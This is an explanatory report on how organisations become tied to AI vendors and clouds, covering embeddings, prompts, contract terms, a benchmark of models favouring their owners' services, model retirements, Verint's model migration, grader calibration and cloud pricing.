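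Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the problem is the same. Training adjusts the similarities between texts but does not fix the meaning of any position in the list. If **R** is a rotation, then (**Ru**) · (**Rv**) = **u** · **v**, so rotating all of a model's embeddings would not change any search results. Nothing in training gives two models the same orientation, and their lists may differ in length. Engineers can train a small program to translate between two models' embeddings, but the translation is only approximate because the models also assign different similarities to the same texts.

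The company therefore has to process all its passages again. Suppose it has 100 million passages of 500 tokens each, or 50 billion tokens. At OpenAI's 2024 prices, this costs $1,000 with text-embedding-3-small ($0.02 per million tokens) or $6,500 with the larger version ($0.13). The company needs the original text for this, so it has to keep that text along with the embeddings. It also needs space for both the old and new embeddings during the move. At 1,536 four-byte numbers per passage, the new embeddings take up about 614 gigabytes.

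Checking that the search still works costs more. Suppose the company takes 1,000 real questions and collects the top 20 passages from the old and new systems for each. If the two lists share 10 passages, there are 30 different passages per question, or 30,000 in all. At 30 seconds each, staff would need 250 hours to judge whether they are relevant. At $60 an hour, that comes to $15,000, or 15 times the cost of the cheaper embeddings. A smaller sample or an AI judge would cut the cost, but someone would still have to check the AI's judgments.

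Engineers also have to reset any score threshold in the code. If the service replies "no answer found" whenever the best score is below 0.7, with the new model's scores it may give that reply far too often or hardly ever.

Changing the model that writes the answers requires none of this. The company can use one vendor's embeddings with another vendor's language model, so it has to re-embed only if it wants better search or the vendor is about to withdraw the embedding model. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum about the 2026 withdrawals, one user argues that embedding models should be long-lived and withdrawn only with a year's notice. OpenAI's list of upcoming withdrawals in November 2026 contained no embedding models.

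### Prompts

Prompts are the easiest part of an application to copy, but they may not work as well with another vendor's model. Anthropic tells developers who have adjusted a prompt extensively that it is probably tuned to OpenAI's models, and recommends reworking it for Claude. A short prompt that anyone could rewrite in an hour is only a weak tie, but the tie can be strong for a company with hundreds of prompts and no tests, because it can't tell which ones work worse after the switch.

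### Terms that forbid building a competitor

A customer that has used a model for two years has a large collection of the model's answers. The customer could use these to train a cheaper replacement, but the vendor's terms may forbid it.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 barred customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. There were exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for developing models that sort or classify data, as long as the customer did not distribute the latter. A customer could therefore use saved output to improve a model it rented from OpenAI, but perhaps not to train a replacement for that model. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 were broader in one respect, because they barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or service, as well as to train competing AI models.

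Vendors revise these terms, so a customer has to check the version in its own contract. A company's lawyers have to judge whether a private assistant for its own staff competes with ChatGPT or Claude. The company can reduce the risk of breaching the terms by recording where each training example came from. Employees' questions, company documents and answers written by staff are not output from the vendor's model. An answer that a model drafted and a lawyer corrected is harder to classify.

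### Code that favours the model owner's other services

A model can also tie its users to its owner's other products. When a programmer asks for code that stores files or translates text, the model often has to choose which company's service the code will use. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark that measures whether models choose their owners' services more often than other models do.

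The benchmark has 20 scenarios in which several companies offer a comparable service, such as storage, speech recognition or messaging. Each scenario has four small Python tasks. The researchers tested ten models whose owners, or close partners of their owners, sell such services, and three with no known link to those sellers: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast. They gave each task in three forms and collected five answers per form from each model, 15,600 in total.

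They then identified the services that each program used. If a program used both Amazon and Google, each got half a point. For model *m* in scenario *s*, the bias is

δ = (share of the owner's services in *m*'s code) − (average share of the same services in the three control models' code),

and a model's final score is the average of δ over the scenarios, weighted by the number of answers in each. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services 47.0% of the time. The control models used them 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of the time, an average of 28.2%. The difference is 18.8 percentage points.

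Subtracting the controls' rate matters because a popular service will appear often in any model's code. GPT-5.4 used Microsoft's or OpenAI's services 27.7% of the time, more often than any other company's, but the controls used them almost as often.

| Model | Company whose services the researchers counted | Bias in single answers (points) | Bias in agent work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
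| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft and OpenAI | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
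| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |

In single answers, six of the ten models significantly favoured their owners' or partners' services, and two significantly avoided them. All seven models tested as agents showed a positive bias when writing a project of ten files, four of which matched the original tasks. When three of these models wrote all ten files in one answer without tools, they used their owners' services less. Google's share in Gemini 2.5 Flash's code fell from 79.0% to 43.2%, while the equivalent share for GPT-5.4 Mini fell only from 43.5% to 37.9%.

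Each project had four later files that did unrelated jobs. A project that began with message delivery, for instance, might later need translation. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in 149 of 197 projects, and in those projects Google accounted for 90.3% of the later files. In comparable cases where the control models also began with Google, they stayed with it in only 45.2% of later files, even though using one supplier can be sensible because it means one bill and one set of passwords. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed with Google no more often than the controls did.

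Catal and colleagues also chose the supplier in the first file themselves. Three models then kept that supplier in 78.2% of later files when it was the model's own company, and in 50.3% when it was a competitor. Ordinary consistency therefore explains only part of the persistence.

The study measures the code and cannot show why a model chose a service. A company might train its model to promote its products, but a model that had simply seen more of its owner's documentation could produce the same scores. The two negative results also make a uniform policy of self-promotion at Google or Amazon less likely. The controls may not be neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias in single answers ranged from −10.0 to +4.8 depending on the choice of controls, so its small negative score means little. The largest positive scores stayed positive with every combination of controls.

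The method for identifying services seems reliable. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own on 398 of 400 samples, although they had used the same samples to refine it. Newer models may behave differently, and the benchmark included none of Anthropic's. The researchers did not measure how much the models' choices of services harmed anyone. A firm that already uses Google's cloud loses nothing when Gemini writes code that uses Google's services, but a firm that wanted to stay independent may discover a year later that its code relies on them.

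Developers can largely prevent a model from favoring its own company's services by listing the suppliers they will accept. In a test with agents, models used their own company's services 67.3% of the time when those services came first in the list, 30.2% when they came last, and 0.7% when the list left them out. The instruction should cover the whole project, because when developers named a supplier for only the first file, the models used that supplier in only 64.5% of later files.

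### How an open-weight model changes each tie

Developers who have a copy of a model's weights depend less on the vendor's permission to use it, but an application fitted to that model is still almost as hard to move to another.

| Tie | With a rented proprietary model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version | The vendor keeps the weights and can retire them | The customer can keep the weights, but has to train again to change to another model family |
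| Conversations and memory | Some may be encrypted or stored only by the vendor | The customer can keep everything as text |
| Tools | The vendor runs many of them | The customer has to run or rent them |
| Request and output formats | Rivals copy most of them | Serving engines copy them too |
| Embeddings | The customer has to redo them if the vendor retires the model | They remain usable as long as the customer keeps the model |
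| Prompts | The customer has to retest them when the vendor retires the model | They need retesting only when the customer chooses to change models |
| Use of answers for training | The terms may forbid building a competitor | Depends on the licence |

The customer gets these benefits only if it can obtain the file. Together AI's *Download model* describes a command that downloads a fine-tuned model as a compressed file. If a service has no such command, a customer that tunes an open-weight model there may be as tied to that service as it would be to OpenAI. Customers should therefore try a download before they spend much on training.

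The licence can matter too. Kimi K3's licence exempts the company's internal document service from its conditions for large businesses. A start-up that planned to sell the same service to other firms would need to check whether its revenue could one day exceed the licence's limits.

Hosting is the main cost of this independence. If the 64 accelerators that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3 rent for $3 an hour each, the company would pay about $140,000 a month, even when nobody is using the service. Suppose it has 2,000 employees who each ask 20 questions a day, and each question uses 10,000 tokens, mostly passages from documents. That comes to 8.8 billion tokens in a month of 22 working days, which would cost about $26,000 through an API charging $3 per million tokens. The company would need to process about 47 billion tokens a month before renting accelerators became cheaper, not counting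 the pay of the engineers who would run them.

A smaller model needs fewer chips. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released in 2025, to fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Four such chips at the same rent would cost less than $9,000 a month. If tests show that the smaller model answers the company's questions well enough, and four chips can handle the busiest hour, the company can save money and hold the weights itself. If only the largest models are good enough, the company will probably do better to rent an open-weight model from one of several hosts and keep its own copy of anything it has tuned.

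## Replacing one language model with another

A customer that rents a language model should expect to replace it within a year or two, even without changing vendors. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. In published tests, prompts have mostly kept working after a change of model, but some failures don't show up in the averages, so each customer has to look for them in its own application.

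### How long vendors keep a model

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice, but the minimum is three months for specialised variants, such as models adapted for programming, and can be as little as two weeks for preview models, which it offers for early trials.

| Model | Announcement | Last day | Notice |
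|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |

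GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when it is retired, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each of its current models, usually a year after release. These dates apply only where Anthropic runs the service. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude have their own schedules, and Anthropic warns customers on cloud platforms not to rely on it to email them about retirements.

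Google sometimes replaces a model without breaking the application. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, in its change log for 8 October, it announced that requests for that model now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who doesn't read the log may learn of the replacement only from a change in the answers. In September Google wrote that its older Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated, but Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects vendors' announcements, lists a 1 December notice about deprecations and automatic routing that covers those models.

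Vendors retire settings and interfaces too. Many test programs set a model's "temperature" to zero to make its answers less random, but the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes this setting. Those programs stop working until someone edits them.

OpenAI's Assistants API, which closed in August 2026, shows how much work customers may have to do when a vendor retires an interface. The *Assistants migration guide* gives a substitute for each part. An "assistant", which combined a choice of model with instructions and tools, becomes a stored prompt. A "thread" of messages becomes a conversation, and a "run", in which the model worked on a thread, becomes a response. The customer's own code now has to manage the exchange between model and tools. Customers can no longer retrieve old threads, so they need their own copies of the messages. Those who switched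 to stored prompts as advised had to move again by 30 November, OpenAI's deadline for withdrawing those too.

### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe from start to finish how their employer, Verint, replaced the language model behind one of its products. Verint sells more than a dozen products built on language models and has to replace the model behind each about once a year. The product in the paper finds answers in a client's documents, mainly for call-centre staff who are helping customers. It handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, and it ran on Claude 3 Haiku before the replacement.

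The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages supplied and to return its answer in XML, a text format with labelled fields. One field marks a question that the model cannot answer, so that the product can display "I don't know". Verint prefers this to a confident wrong answer, but a model that gives up too often is no use either. The team chose a replacement in six steps:

1. List the models that meet the company's rules on bias, privacy, licences, cost and regional availability.
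2. Remove any that cannot keep to the output format.
3. Count each model's "I don't know" replies, and estimate how its share of correct answers compares with the old model's.
4. Remove models that are slower, give up more often or are less accurate.
5. Check the style of the answers, and adjust the prompt if necessary.
6. Choose a model, or a combination, that covers every region and type of input at a good price.

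Eleven models passed the first step. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models failed the second because they did not consistently produce valid XML. The product's code reads the answer and the "I don't know" mark from particular fields, so it cannot use a correct answer in the wrong format. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar fault, which the team fixed by adding examples of correct output to the prompt. Casey and colleagues mention this fix only for Qwen3-32B, so the same examples might have been enough to fix the gpt-oss models.

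The team tested the rest on Verint's own questions and on HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions require facts from more than one text. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the share of correct answers compared with Claude 3 Haiku.

| Candidate | Verint's questions | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | −9.3 | −1.3 | Rejected on accuracy |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 | +2.4 | Rejected because the gain was uncertain |
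| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | +3.4 | Rejected because the gain was uncertain |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 | +7.2 | Rejected as too slow |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | +5.6 | +5.5 | Rejected on style |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | +8.2 | Passed, but expensive |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | Passed, but expensive |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | Passed, at a middling price |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for files |
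| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen as the main model |

Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but Verint could use it in only one of the four regions listed outside the United States. Qwen3-32B was available in all four, was in the cheapest price band and answered in a little over half the time Claude 3 Haiku took. Qwen3-32B cannot process files, so Verint uses Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for those. The study lists Nova 2 Lite in only one of the four regions, so it is unclear how the product handles files in the other three.

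Nova Lite and Gemma 3 may have been good enough. The team wanted to avoid a loss of quality, but it rejected both models because it could not be confident that they were *better* than the old one. A firm could instead set the largest loss it would accept, perhaps two points, and keep every model for which it can rule out a larger loss. Neither model would have passed this test, because the estimates allowed for a loss of almost five points on Verint's questions. The firm would need more test questions to find out whether the loss was within its limit.

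The six steps also leave out how long each candidate will remain available. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own service in October 2025, so a customer that had chosen it on another platform might soon have had to repeat the process. Qwen3-32B has open weights, so Verint would not have to replace it if one host withdrew it.

### Calibrating an automatic grader

People could not read every answer from so many models, so Verint had Claude 4 Sonnet grade the answers. The team first measured the grader's mistakes by having three people judge 146 answers together without seeing its grades.

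The three judges did not always agree at first. One question was about which benefits a person could claim after voluntary redundancy, and two of the three accepted an answer that left some out. The group then agreed that any answer to a question calling for a list must include every item. In another case, one judge misread the source and accepted a wrong answer.

The team compared these judgments with those of five automatic graders. The best one received the source passages and instructions to prioritize them over the test's reference answer. On Verint's questions, it passed about 90% of the correct answers and about 38% of the wrong ones. A relevance grader from RAGAS, a widely used testing toolkit, passed 81% of both, so its grades didn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

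Suppose a grader has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.4, and it passes 80% of a new model's answers. If *t* is the true share of correct answers, then

0.8 = 0.9*t* + 0.4(1 − *t*), so *t* = (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.8.

In a batch of 1,000 answers, the grader passes 720 of the 800 correct ones and 80 of the 200 wrong ones. The pass rate equals the true rate of 80% only because the 80 wrong answers that pass offset the 80 correct ones that fail. If the grader passed 70% of another model's answers, with the same error rates, the true share of correct answers would be (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 60%. The two models' pass rates would then differ by 10 points and their true rates by 20.

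The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates it uses. Verint's false-positive rate was based on only 14 wrong answers, and its 90% interval ran from 19% to 58%. Across that interval, a pass rate of 80% could mean that 69% to 86% of answers were correct. Comparing two models is more reliable, because the one with the higher pass rate stays ahead whatever the exact error rates, as long as the grader is equally lenient to both. The team had to drop a third question set, SQuAD, because the judges found too few wrong answers in it to measure how often the grader would pass one.

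Casey and colleagues use a slightly different formula. They repeat the calculation many times with error rates drawn from the plausible range, which gives an interval for the difference between two models. They also assume that each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the grader sees it, which gives a true share of 58% instead of 80% in the example above. When models are usually right, this assumption pulls all the estimates towards the middle, so the differences in the table are probably too small, but the order of the models doesn't change.

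### Whether prompts carry over

The prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku worked well with no changes other than the format examples for Qwen3-32B. Verint then tried to improve it for Nova 2 Lite. The team rewrote it by hand following Amazon's advice, used Amazon's automatic rewriting tool, and ran MIPROv2, a program that writes many versions of a prompt, tests them and keeps the best.

Putting the main instructions in capitals raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Verint's questions and 1.7 on HotpotQA, but both gains were within the margin of error. Amazon's tool raised accuracy by 2.5 points on Verint's questions and lowered it by 3.3 on HotpotQA. The better MIPROv2 prompt raised accuracy by 8.0 points on Verint's questions but did not improve it on HotpotQA, although MIPROv2 had tuned the prompt on other HotpotQA questions. The prompt also raised the share of "I don't know" replies on Verint's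 questions from 2.1% to 7.5%, presumably because half of its training examples came with passages that did not match the question.

Prompts that a program has tuned closely to one model may work less well on others. In one experiment in *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tuned a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the other ten. The task was to decide whether a statement followed from a short text, contradicted it or did neither. A prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, or about six answers in 400, compared with a plain prompt on the same model.

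Although the average change was small, the receiving models changed about one decision in ten, so most of the gains and losses must have cancelled out, as they did in Rane's quantised image classifier. A customer whose staff have learned which questions the old model gets right may notice the changed answers even if the score stays the same.

Prompts tuned for one language model often helped others solve chess puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) started from a one-sentence prompt telling the model to find the best move. They tuned prompts for several models, then tested the best prompt from each of seven on the other models. In 31 of these 49 transfers, the model solved more of the 559 puzzles. It solved fewer in 16 and the same number in two.

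The results depended heavily on which prompt was transferred. One tuned for Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, improved the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6% with it, higher than the 16.3% it averaged with the best method of tuning a prompt for DeepSeek directly. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite brought the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the other seven. A prompt's success on the old model is therefore a poor guide to how well it will transfer.

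The two studies probably differ partly because of how well the models did with the starting prompts. With the one-sentence prompt, the models in the transfer test solved only 6% to 32% of the chess puzzles, so general advice, such as looking at checks and captures first, could help any of them. Format also mattered, because replies that the scoring program could not read counted as wrong. On the statement task, the plain prompt may already have contained most of what the models needed, so that tuning mainly corrected one model's mistakes.

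Verint's result is the most relevant to a business, but it compared newer models with an older one, so a better model could have made up for a prompt that suited it poorly. The attempts to rewrite the prompt for Nova 2 Lite are a more direct test, and they showed no clear loss from keeping the original. The original prompt mostly set out rules, such as using only the passages supplied, that any capable model should be able to follow. A prompt full of examples and warnings aimed at one model's habits is more likely to need changes when the model is replaced.

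### Changing models in the middle of a conversation

If a service changes models during a conversation, the new model has to continue from answers that another model wrote. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models. One model handled every turn but the last, and the other wrote the final answer. They compared each pair's score with the second model's score when it handled the whole conversation. They used 200 conversations for each of two tasks.

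The first task was to answer a series of questions about a passage. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the words of the final answer matched the reference answer. Switching models changed it by between −0.045 and +0.042. The effect was statistically significant for 16 of the 72 model pairs, compared with about four expected by chance. The second model could still see the passage, but Khraishi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier answers instead of checking the text again. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower when it followed any other model than when it continued from its own answers.

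The effects were larger on the second task, in which each of three turns added instructions on things like length, format or required words. An answer succeeded only if, at the end, it followed all of them. The success rate fell by almost eight points when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano, and by six when Gemini 3 Flash took over from GPT-5 mini. It rose by 13 points when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user would not necessarily have gained from this switch, because the comparison is with GPT-5 nano working alone, not with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

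The two tasks differ in how much the second model depends on earlier turns. When the task is to answer questions about a passage, the passage itself is usually enough, and a slightly different wording loses only part of the score. In the instruction task, missing one rule turns a success into a failure, and a model given two well-formatted answers is likely to copy their format. The effect depends on which model comes first, so an average over all pairs would hide it.

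Much of the pattern is still predictable. Khraishi and colleagues modelled the effect of changing from model A to model B as

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + error,

where μ is the average effect, α(A) measures how A's text affects the models that follow it, and β(B) how B responds to text from other models. This explained 70% of the variation on the first task and 74% on the second. A company that switches among many models could therefore estimate two numbers for each one and test fully only the pairs that look risky. But β was only weakly related between the two tasks, so the company would have to estimate it on its own conversations.

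### A checklist for the move

1. Find out which models the application uses and when each will end. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, and OpenAI's API gives a shutdown date that a program can check automatically. Google's customers should also look for automatic routing in its change log.

2. Write the tests while the old model is still running. Use real questions, including some that the documents cannot answer, and save the old model's replies, because nobody will be able to produce them after it retires. Include plenty of wrong answers among those that people grade. With 100 instead of 14, the interval for Verint's false-positive rate would have narrowed to roughly 30% to 46%. The same graded answers can serve for the next replacement, which makes that one cheaper.

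3. Try the old prompt first. If a model breaks the output format, add examples before rejecting it. Test any rewritten prompt on a second set of questions, since a version that does well on one set can do badly on another.

4. Run both models in parallel. The company can send a copy of some real requests to the new model without showing users its answers, then compare the two models' quality, speed and cost. One per cent of Verint's traffic for a week would be about 12,000 chats. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 would appear in about 12 of them, while the 251 questions in Verint's two remaining test sets would have only a 22% chance of revealing it at all.

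5. Give the new model new conversations first, and let open ones finish on the old model if there is time. If not, replay saved conversations through the new model before the change, as Khraishi and colleagues recommend. A short instruction at the point of change may help. The company should also record which model wrote each answer, so that engineers can trace a complaint to the change.

6. Keep a way back. The old model can serve as the fallback only until its retirement date. With 60 days' notice, a company that wants two weeks of normal use with the old model still available has 46 days to choose, test and switch. After that, the best fallback is another candidate that passed the tests, which would also be useful if a provider suddenly became unavailable.

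7. Watch for failures that appear only in use. Verint's product works in several languages, but the team tested it only in English and relied on published claims about the new models' other languages. Accuracy scores can also miss a change that users dislike. Nova Pro's typical answer to a HotpotQA question was 18 words long, compared with about 108 for Claude 3 Haiku, and call-centre staff might find that either refreshingly brief or too short to be useful. Other programs that read the model's replies may depend on a phrase that the new model never uses. For the first few weeks, someone should read a sample of live answers every day and compare the rates of format errors, "I don't know" replies and repeated questions with those from before the change.

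## Buying computing power from a cloud provider

A company that trains its own model, or runs an open-weight one, usually rents the chips from a cloud provider. If it rents many chips, the spending it has promised the provider is usually a much larger obstacle to leaving than the charges for moving its data out. Public debate about leaving a cloud has centred on those charges, known as egress fees.

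### How a cloud contract ties the customer

Providers generally let customers upload data for free but charge an egress fee for each gigabyte transferred out. List prices range from about $0.05 to $0.09 per gigabyte, with lower rates for larger volumes. A customer that leaves pays the fee once, while one that stores its data in one cloud and trains in another pays every time the data moves between them. Egress fees can therefore discourage using several clouds at once (multihoming) more than leaving a provider completely.

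Committed spend is a promise to buy a set amount over a period in return for a discount. Suppose a company has promised a provider $12 million a year, and a rival would do a quarter of the work for 20% less, or $2.4 million instead of $3 million. Moving that work would save $600,000 a year if the company had made no promise, but it still owes its provider the full $12 million, so the move would add $2.4 million a year to its costs. Some contracts count models and software bought through the cloud's marketplace towards the total, so a company that is short of its target has a reason to rent its language model there too.

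Large customers also reserve chips, which means paying for a fixed number over a fixed term whether or not they use them. At a 30% discount, a customer pays 70% of the usual hourly price for every hour of the term, so reserving saves money only if it expects to need the chip more than 70% of the time, after allowing for the chance that it will want to switch to a rival before the term ends. The customer also loses if market prices fall and gains if they rise. If it reserves 1,000 chips for three years at $3 an hour and the market price drops to $2.50 after the first year, it overpays by about $8.8 million.

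Providers want long contracts because they have long financial commitments of their own. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four or five years, while a large data-centre lease usually runs for 15 or more. Customers are willing to agree because chips are scarce. A customer that gives up its reserved chips may find that a rival provider has none to rent, whatever its list price. Marciniak points out that firms with enough capital can reserve scarce capacity years ahead, which leaves less for everyone else.

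Start-ups often begin on free credits, which work like the low introductory prices in Farrell and Klemperer's model. At $3 per GPU-hour, $100,000 of credit pays for 46 GPUs for a month. The credit itself does little to keep a start-up from leaving, because only the unspent part would be lost. By the time the credit runs out, however, the start-up has built its systems on that provider's services. Marciniak similarly argues that credits may steer university researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform, but does not measure how often this happens.

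Some of those services are managed training services, which start the machines, restart a job after a chip fails and save the model's progress. The customer describes each job in the provider's own format and connects it to the provider's storage and logs, so this setup has to change before the job can run elsewhere. *Cloud Revolution* (Gurung, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable problem in ordinary software, where a program built on Amazon's Lambda service needs substantial rewriting before it runs on Microsoft's equivalent. The paper recommends containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages containers on many machines. A team that trains models this way has to maintain more of the system itself, but it can move most of that system to another provider.

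Access rules are easy to forget when estimating the cost of moving to another provider. Each cloud has its own identity and access management (IAM) system, which records who may read which files and which programs may start which machines. A company may have thousands of these rules, and engineers have to rewrite them for the new provider. They also need to test the new rules carefully, because a rule that is too loose doesn't stop a program the way an overly strict one does, and can expose private data without any sign of trouble.

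Finally, some products, such as Trainium chips and Gemini models, are available on only some clouds. Patel and colleagues write that several smaller clouds in which Nvidia has invested, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, have a strong incentive to avoid rival chips. Prices can also tie customers to one cloud. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. A company that relies on this software may therefore pay more on a rival cloud.

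### One petabyte against 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a company stores one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data and rents 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each. Moving the data out costs between $50,000 and $90,000 at list prices, and renting the GPUs for a 30-day month costs $2.16 million. The egress fee is 2% to 4% of one month's rent.

Other costs of leaving can be much larger:

| Cost | Amount | Equivalent rent for the 1,000 GPUs |
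|---|---|---|
| Egress fee for one petabyte | $50,000 to $90,000 | 17 to 30 hours |
| New GPUs standing idle while the data arrives at 10 gigabits a second | $667,000 | 9 days |
| Eight months left on a one-year reservation | $17.5 million | 8 months |

The company can avoid most of the second cost by copying the data before renting the new chips, or by using a faster connection. It cannot avoid the third unless the provider lets it resell the chips or use the money for something else. Because it must pay the $17.5 million whether it stays or leaves, any price the rival charges is an extra expense. If it has no other use for more chips, even a half-price offer is no reason to move before the reservation ends.

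After that, the egress fee hardly matters. Switching to a rival that charges $2 an hour would save the company $24,000 a day, enough to cover the fee in two to four days.

In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address how large providers bundle their products. The example supports them for companies with many GPUs. The fee is also trivial for the company with the document service, which would pay about $70 to move its 100 million passages and their embeddings, roughly 800 gigabytes in total.

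Egress fees are larger relative to rent for a customer with a lot of data and little computing. If a hospital stores a petabyte of scans and rents ten GPUs for $21,600 a month, the fee for moving the scans out equals two to four months' rent. A company that moves a petabyte between two clouds every month would pay $600,000 to $1.08 million a year in egress fees.

Customers who leave for good may not have to pay the egress fee. Microsoft says it has abolished egress fees worldwide for customers who move their data to another provider or to their own machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives credits for the cost of the transfer, according to The Stack. Credit that arrives after the final bill is of little use to a customer who has left, so customers may want to check the timing before they move.

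### Clouds that invest in AI laboratories

The largest buyers of computing power are AI laboratories, and some of their cloud providers also invest in them. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on three such partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares in the laboratories, rights to part of their revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exclude rivals. The laboratories received money and discounted computing, but had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

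Money that a laboratory must spend with one supplier is worth less than cash. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion and requires the laboratory to spend $4 billion of it on the company's services. If a rival would do the same work for 20% less, the requirement costs the laboratory $800 million. The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could raise the laboratories' switching costs, both because of such terms and because engineers adapt their work to the partner's systems. The staff described possible effects on competition but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

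Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the companies replaced that exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to supply any new capacity. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. API products that OpenAI developed with other companies would remain exclusive to Azure. A few days later OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years.

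OpenAI gained the freedom to use other clouds, but the same agreement committed it to buy more than six times as much from Microsoft as under its AWS contract. After that, the volume it had promised to buy affected its choice of supplier more than the exclusivity clause did. The changes also affect ordinary customers, because these agreements determine which clouds sell which models. The terms changed twice in ten months, so a company choosing a cloud for one model should ask how long the cloud has the right to sell it.

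Anthropic has spread its purchases more widely. It uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and in November 2025 it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Its largest TPU deal, announced in October 2025, covers up to a million chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic is buying 400,000 of them for about $10 billion and renting the other 600,000 from Google in a contract worth an estimated $42 billion. At their estimated price of $1.60 per chip per hour, that would pay for about five years of use.

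Anthropic has three kinds of chip, so it can move work between suppliers more easily than most customers can, and losing one supplier would not leave it without chips. But it owes money to several suppliers at once, and all of those contracts would still bind it if demand for its models fell.

### Using a rival chip to bargain

A customer can save money just by having the option to buy a rival's chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia chips because it could have bought TPUs, although it had not yet used any. They argue that Nvidia would rather invest in its largest customers than cut prices, because a price cut would reduce its profit margins and alarm its shareholders. If a customer spends that investment on Nvidia's chips, it affects the customer's cash much as a rebate would.

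Public figures give a similar number. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, or at most $10 billion per gigawatt. If the systems for one gigawatt cost about $35 billion, that would cover about 29% of their price.

The 30% estimate is probably generous. OpenAI would give Nvidia shares in exchange for the money, so the investment is a discount only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for them. The September plan was also a letter of intent, which did not oblige Nvidia to invest the full amount. The link to TPUs is an inference, since Nvidia might have wanted to help a large customer pay for its chips even if Google had offered nothing.

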